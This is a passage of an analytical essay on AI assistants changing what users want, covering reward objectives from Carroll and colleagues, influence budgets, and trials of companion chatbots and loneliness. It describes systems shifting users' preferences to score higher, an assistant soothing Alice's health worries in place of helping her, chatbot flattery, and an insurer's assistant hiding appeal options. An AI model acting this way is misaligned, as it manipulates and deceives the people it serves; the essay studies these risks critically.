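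They also prove a more general result about users who can change from one state of mind to another but not back. If the best average score after the change is higher than the best average without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will score highest by causing the change. In Nadia's case, choosing talks over evenings loses 1.1 points a Friday for twenty Fridays, or 22 in all, and then gains 6.5 a Friday. A system planning for the next twenty Fridays would arrange evenings, but one planning for twenty-four would shift her wants.

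Making systems short-sighted, which seems an obvious solution, creates a different problem. Clickbait gets a click now but reduces users' trust in the site later, so a system that looks only one step ahead is rewarded for serving it. Avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer time horizons.

Final reward is even more permissive, because it scores everything that came before by what the person wants at the end. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. The assistant is trained to maximize her future satisfaction, so instead of helping her eat healthily, it soothes her worries about her health. She ends up eating badly without guilt and is truly satisfied. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of answers they have already read resembles this objective, which may help explain why chatbots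 flatter people.

Initial reward would have protected both Alice and Nadia, but it can lock people into whatever they wanted when the system first measured their wants. A therapy chatbot that took a patient's starting preferences as its standard might encourage the unhealthy habits of thought he came in with. If a prison gave the prisoner an assistant in year six, the assistant would judge everything afterwards by her wish to stay. If a visit from her daughter then made her restless, it might score best by settling her down again. Asking her every year what she wants would not help much, because a person whose wants the system has locked in will repeat them.

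Judging by initial wants can also make someone miserable. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he will hate the life once he has it. An assistant that judged by his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

Carroll and colleagues compare five other objectives:

| Objective | What the system aims for | Main drawback |
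|---|---|---|
| Natural shifts | What the user would have wanted at each point without the system | Gives up on helping people improve their wants, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time | What the user wants at each moment, without altering how those wants develop | Often leaves the system nothing to do |
| Myopic | What the user wants now, looking one step ahead | Can reward clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
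| Privileged | One set of wants that somebody has picked as correct | Somebody has to pick it |
| ParetoUD | An outcome at least as good as having no system, by every set of wants the user could come to have | Often permits only doing nothing |

The last of these, ParetoUD, is their own cautious-sounding proposal. How much it protects Nadia depends on what her life would be like without the assistant. If she would have spent every Friday alone, at 0 points, the talks beat having no system both by her original wants (1.9 to 0) and by her later ones (9.5 to 0). No other plan does better by her later wants, so ParetoUD would allow the assistant to shift her wants. It would not allow this if she would have found company by herself one Friday in four, worth 2.5 points. The rule therefore gives the least protection to people who would be worst off without the assistant.

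Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious to be of much use. Their comparison uses deliberately simple examples and doesn't prove that a ninth objective could not do better, but they give a reason to doubt that one could. The same numbers can describe a man becoming a conspiracy theorist or a child coming to love the violin after hating the first lessons. Most people would object to the first change and welcome the second, so the numbers alone aren't enough to determine which influence is acceptable.

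### Limits on influence

*Constructive Alignment* accepts that AI systems will change what people want, and tries to limit the change. It compares how a person's preferences develop under the system's influence to how they would develop under a baseline, such as minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor. The difference between the two must stay below a set maximum at every moment, and the sum of the differences over time must stay within a fixed limit.

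Suppose that Nadia's wish to see people would have stayed at 10 without the assistant, but falls by one point a month with it. The monthly distances are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, which add up to 21 over half a year. If the budget were 15, the assistant would exceed it in the sixth month. (*Constructive Alignment* describes the maximum as a limit on speed, but as written it limits how far apart the two paths may be at any moment.)

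This is a sensible limit on large changes, but it ignores their direction. An assistant that helped a withdrawn man to want friends could use up as much of its budget as one that led Nadia to stop wanting them. The limit also depends heavily on the baseline. No AI was involved when the prisoner lost her wish to leave, so if the baseline is minimal intervention, an assistant that kept her resigned would be at a distance of zero, while one that revived her wish would use up some of its budget. *Constructive Alignment* concedes that such a baseline is not enough where people's preferences already encode harms such as discrimination or addiction.

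Its other constraints help in some cases. One forbids the system to make a person's factual errors worse, so the assistant couldn't tell Nadia that everyone in her new city is unfriendly. Another requires that the person could endorse what happened in retrospect, but she would be judging by the wants she ended up with, so Alice's assistant would pass. Under a third, which comes closest to Berlin's open doors, a system should do more to preserve someone's options the less sure it is of what she wants. But this constraint is weakest when the system is confident, and a system that has spent months shaping Nadia's wants may have good reason to be confident about them.

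Personalised advice can also do political harm that a limit of this kind would miss. *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas* (2025), a commentary in the journal *Philosophy & Technology*, argues that personalised AI advisers risk stabilising domination by turning structural injustices into challenges for the individual. Suppose a warehouse changes shifts at a day's notice, and four hundred workers separately ask their AI assistants how to cope. Each gets good advice about sleep and child care. Their preferences may hardly change, but the manager's power is safer than if they had talked to one another.

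The commentary proposes that non-domination should take priority, that the public should be able to contest the norms behind the advice, and that designers should recognise that some civic burdens cannot be personalised. On this view the assistants should presumably mention the union. That seems right, though it would take some care to avoid pushing four hundred people towards the designers' politics.

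### Do companion chatbots meet the want for company?

Companion chatbots are a good test of these worries because they offer an easy substitute for human companionship, which many of their users want and find hard to get.

AI companions seem to make people feel less lonely for a while. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people talked to a chatbot for fifteen minutes a day for a week, and their average loneliness score fell from 36.64 before a session to 30.74 after it. In another of the paper's experiments, fifteen minutes with a chatbot helped about as much as fifteen minutes with a human stranger, while watching YouTube made no significant difference. But the lower scores were measured just after a conversation. Loneliness also declined over the week, but it declined in a control group that only answered the daily questions too, so the chatbot probably doesn't explain the weekly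 decline.

Trials that look for a lasting benefit have mostly not found one. The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes the university's experiment on 296 first-year students. For two weeks, each student texted another student, chatted with a supportive bot called Sam, or wrote a one-sentence journal entry each day. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely, by around nine per cent according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Chatting with Sam improved students' mood in the moment but reduced loneliness no more than journaling did. The researchers point out that students have plenty of chances to meet people, and that a chatbot might do more for isolated elderly adults.

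In a much larger trial, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) also found no lasting effects. They assigned 2,028 British adults to chatbots adjusted to act more or less eager for a relationship. After four weeks of conversations every weekday, the chatbots that acted more eager had made no measurable difference to a combined score for loneliness and social connection.

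Other studies have tested whether AI replaces time with people. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, by a tenth of a standard deviation, and saw more people in person. Their average gain in time spent socialising was not statistically significant (p = 0.077), but the gap between the groups grew from day to day. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after the trial ended. More people dropped out of the one-day group (26 per cent against 14), though an analysis that allowed for this gave similar results.

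Most of these people used ChatGPT for practical tasks, so the trial provides little evidence about companion chatbots. But it suggests that an assistant can reduce people's contact with each other without changing what they want. Some participants said they had asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas when they could no longer ask the AI. They may have wanted company just as much while they were using the AI, but had fewer occasions for it.

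*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the longest study of companion users, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were more socially involved with chatbots at that point spent less time with people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower well-being. But the study did not assign anyone to use chatbots, and it measured chatbot use and time with people in the same survey, so people who had lost touch with their friends may have turned to chatbots afterwards.

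### A need met, or a want that faded?

Even if a chatbot did reduce loneliness permanently, people's loneliness scores wouldn't show why. Loneliness is roughly the gap between the company people want and the company they have, so it shrinks if they get more company or want less. One common questionnaire asks how often people feel "unhappy doing so many things alone". Nadia's answer would improve whether she did fewer things alone or did just as many alone and stopped minding.

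To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to measure separately how lonely people are, how much company they have and how much they want. Guingrich and Graziano (2025) come closest in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*. They assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games. At intervals, they asked participants to rate from 1 to 5 how much they wanted company, support or someone to talk to "right now".

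The Replika group scored higher than the word-game group on wanting company on day 7 (1.95 against 1.46) and day 14 (1.94 against 1.49), whereas it should have scored lower if the chatbot had made that want fade. The groups didn't differ significantly on day 21, and loneliness didn't differ between them at any point. The questions didn't specify human company, so some people may have been reporting a wish to talk to Replika.

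Kirk and colleagues found that people assigned to relationship-seeking chatbots became more inclined to look for AI companionship in future than people assigned to colder ones, by nearly 6 points out of 100. The first group also found their chatbots less engaging over the weeks. Across the whole trial, 23 per cent of participants came to like their chatbot less while growing sadder about parting from it. This looks more like adding a new want, as Berlin's "hidden persuader" does when he sells soap, than shrinking an old one.

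*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports the nearest thing to a fading want. After discussing a personal problem with a chatbot that agreed with them, people were more likely to feel they had talked about it enough than people whose chatbot stayed neutral. They also expected to need more effort to make a friend or relative understand. In a separate three-week trial with 1,364 people, users of the agreeable chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social contact (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), but they spent just as much time with other people. They seem to have judged human company by a higher standard, so if anything they had more unmet wants than before.

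None of these experiments shows a deployed system reducing its users' want for human company, so that effect remains a prediction. Carroll and colleagues mention flattery by chatbots and clickbait in recommender systems as documented cases of undesirable influence, but getting approval or clicks from people is different from getting them to want less. The trials are only weak evidence against the prediction, because they lasted a few weeks and the prisoner took years to stop wanting to leave. A better test would resemble the pardon that revealed which prisoner really didn't care about getting out. After a year, researchers could invite chatbot users and a comparison group to a real dinner and compare how many from each group go.

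### When is it a service to help someone want less?

An assistant can serve people by helping them want less. Whether it does depends on whether the obstacle to what they want cannot be removed, whether they knew what the assistant was doing and agreed to it, whether their options stay open, and who benefits from the change.

Helping someone give up a desire is easiest to defend when nobody can reverse the loss behind it. Suppose Martin drove a bus for thirty years until an eye disease ended his career, and his specialists agree that nothing will restore his sight. He dreams about his old route and wakes up miserable. He asks an AI assistant to help him stop longing to drive. It helps him grieve, and it finds him a tandem cycling club and a job training new drivers by ear. It also watches for new treatments and promises to tell him if one appears.

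Martin seems to gain nothing by continuing to long for his bus. Longing can't restore his sight, and he has nobody to petition. Refusing to help him, on the principle that people shouldn't adapt to what they can't have, would deny him peace of mind and do nothing for him. The help also fits the research on goal disengagement, because it gives him something new to pursue. Berlin could accept all this, since Martin needn't claim to have become freer.

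Now suppose that an operation would restore Martin's sight, but his insurer refuses to pay for it. The insurer also supplies the assistant, which has the same conversations with him, just as kindly, but says nothing about appeals, and he ends up just as peaceful. This is Hindriks's deliberate dictator problem on a small scale, because the insurer is keeping Martin from regaining his sight while also getting him to stop wanting it. If freedom were nonfrustration, the insurer could say that it had freed him.

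A reader might not be able to tell the two assistants apart from a transcript of the conversations without also knowing about the operation and who was saving money. Gaining from someone's acceptance is not wrong in itself, since grief counsellors charge fees. But the gain is a reason to get a second opinion on whether the obstacle is permanent, especially when the only party saying so is the one that gains.

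Nadia's obstacle is neither fixed nor easy to remove, so her agreement matters more. Suppose she tells the assistant in March that she is exhausted and would like to stop minding her empty Fridays until the summer. Helping her do this seems to serve her, even though the assistant could have found her company three times in ten. She is doing what the Stoics did, with better help. Her case raises only the problem of Stoic retreat, because nobody has wronged her.

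She has to agree before her wants change, because afterwards she would approve of almost anything the assistant had done. But holding her to what she said in March risks the lock-in that Carroll and colleagues describe. A time limit on the agreement would help with both problems. In June the assistant could start suggesting evenings out again, whether or not she still missed them, and she could decline. This would give some weight both to what she wanted in March and to what she wants in June.

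If Nadia never agreed to anything, and the company behind the assistant earns more the longer she talks to it, her case is much closer to the dictator's than to the Stoic's. Someone else has changed her wants, profits from the change, and can cite her contentment as proof of good service. The comparison isn't exact, because the company may not have meant to do this and has forbidden nothing. As with the soap advertiser, the complaint has to be that she is less her own master.

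Her options may still shrink, because people stop inviting someone who never comes. She has also acquired a master by Epictetus's definition, since the company can change or withdraw the companion whenever it likes. The company could not learn any of this from her satisfaction ratings. To show that it had served her, it would have to find out how often she sees other people and whether she would still accept an invitation to go out on a Friday.
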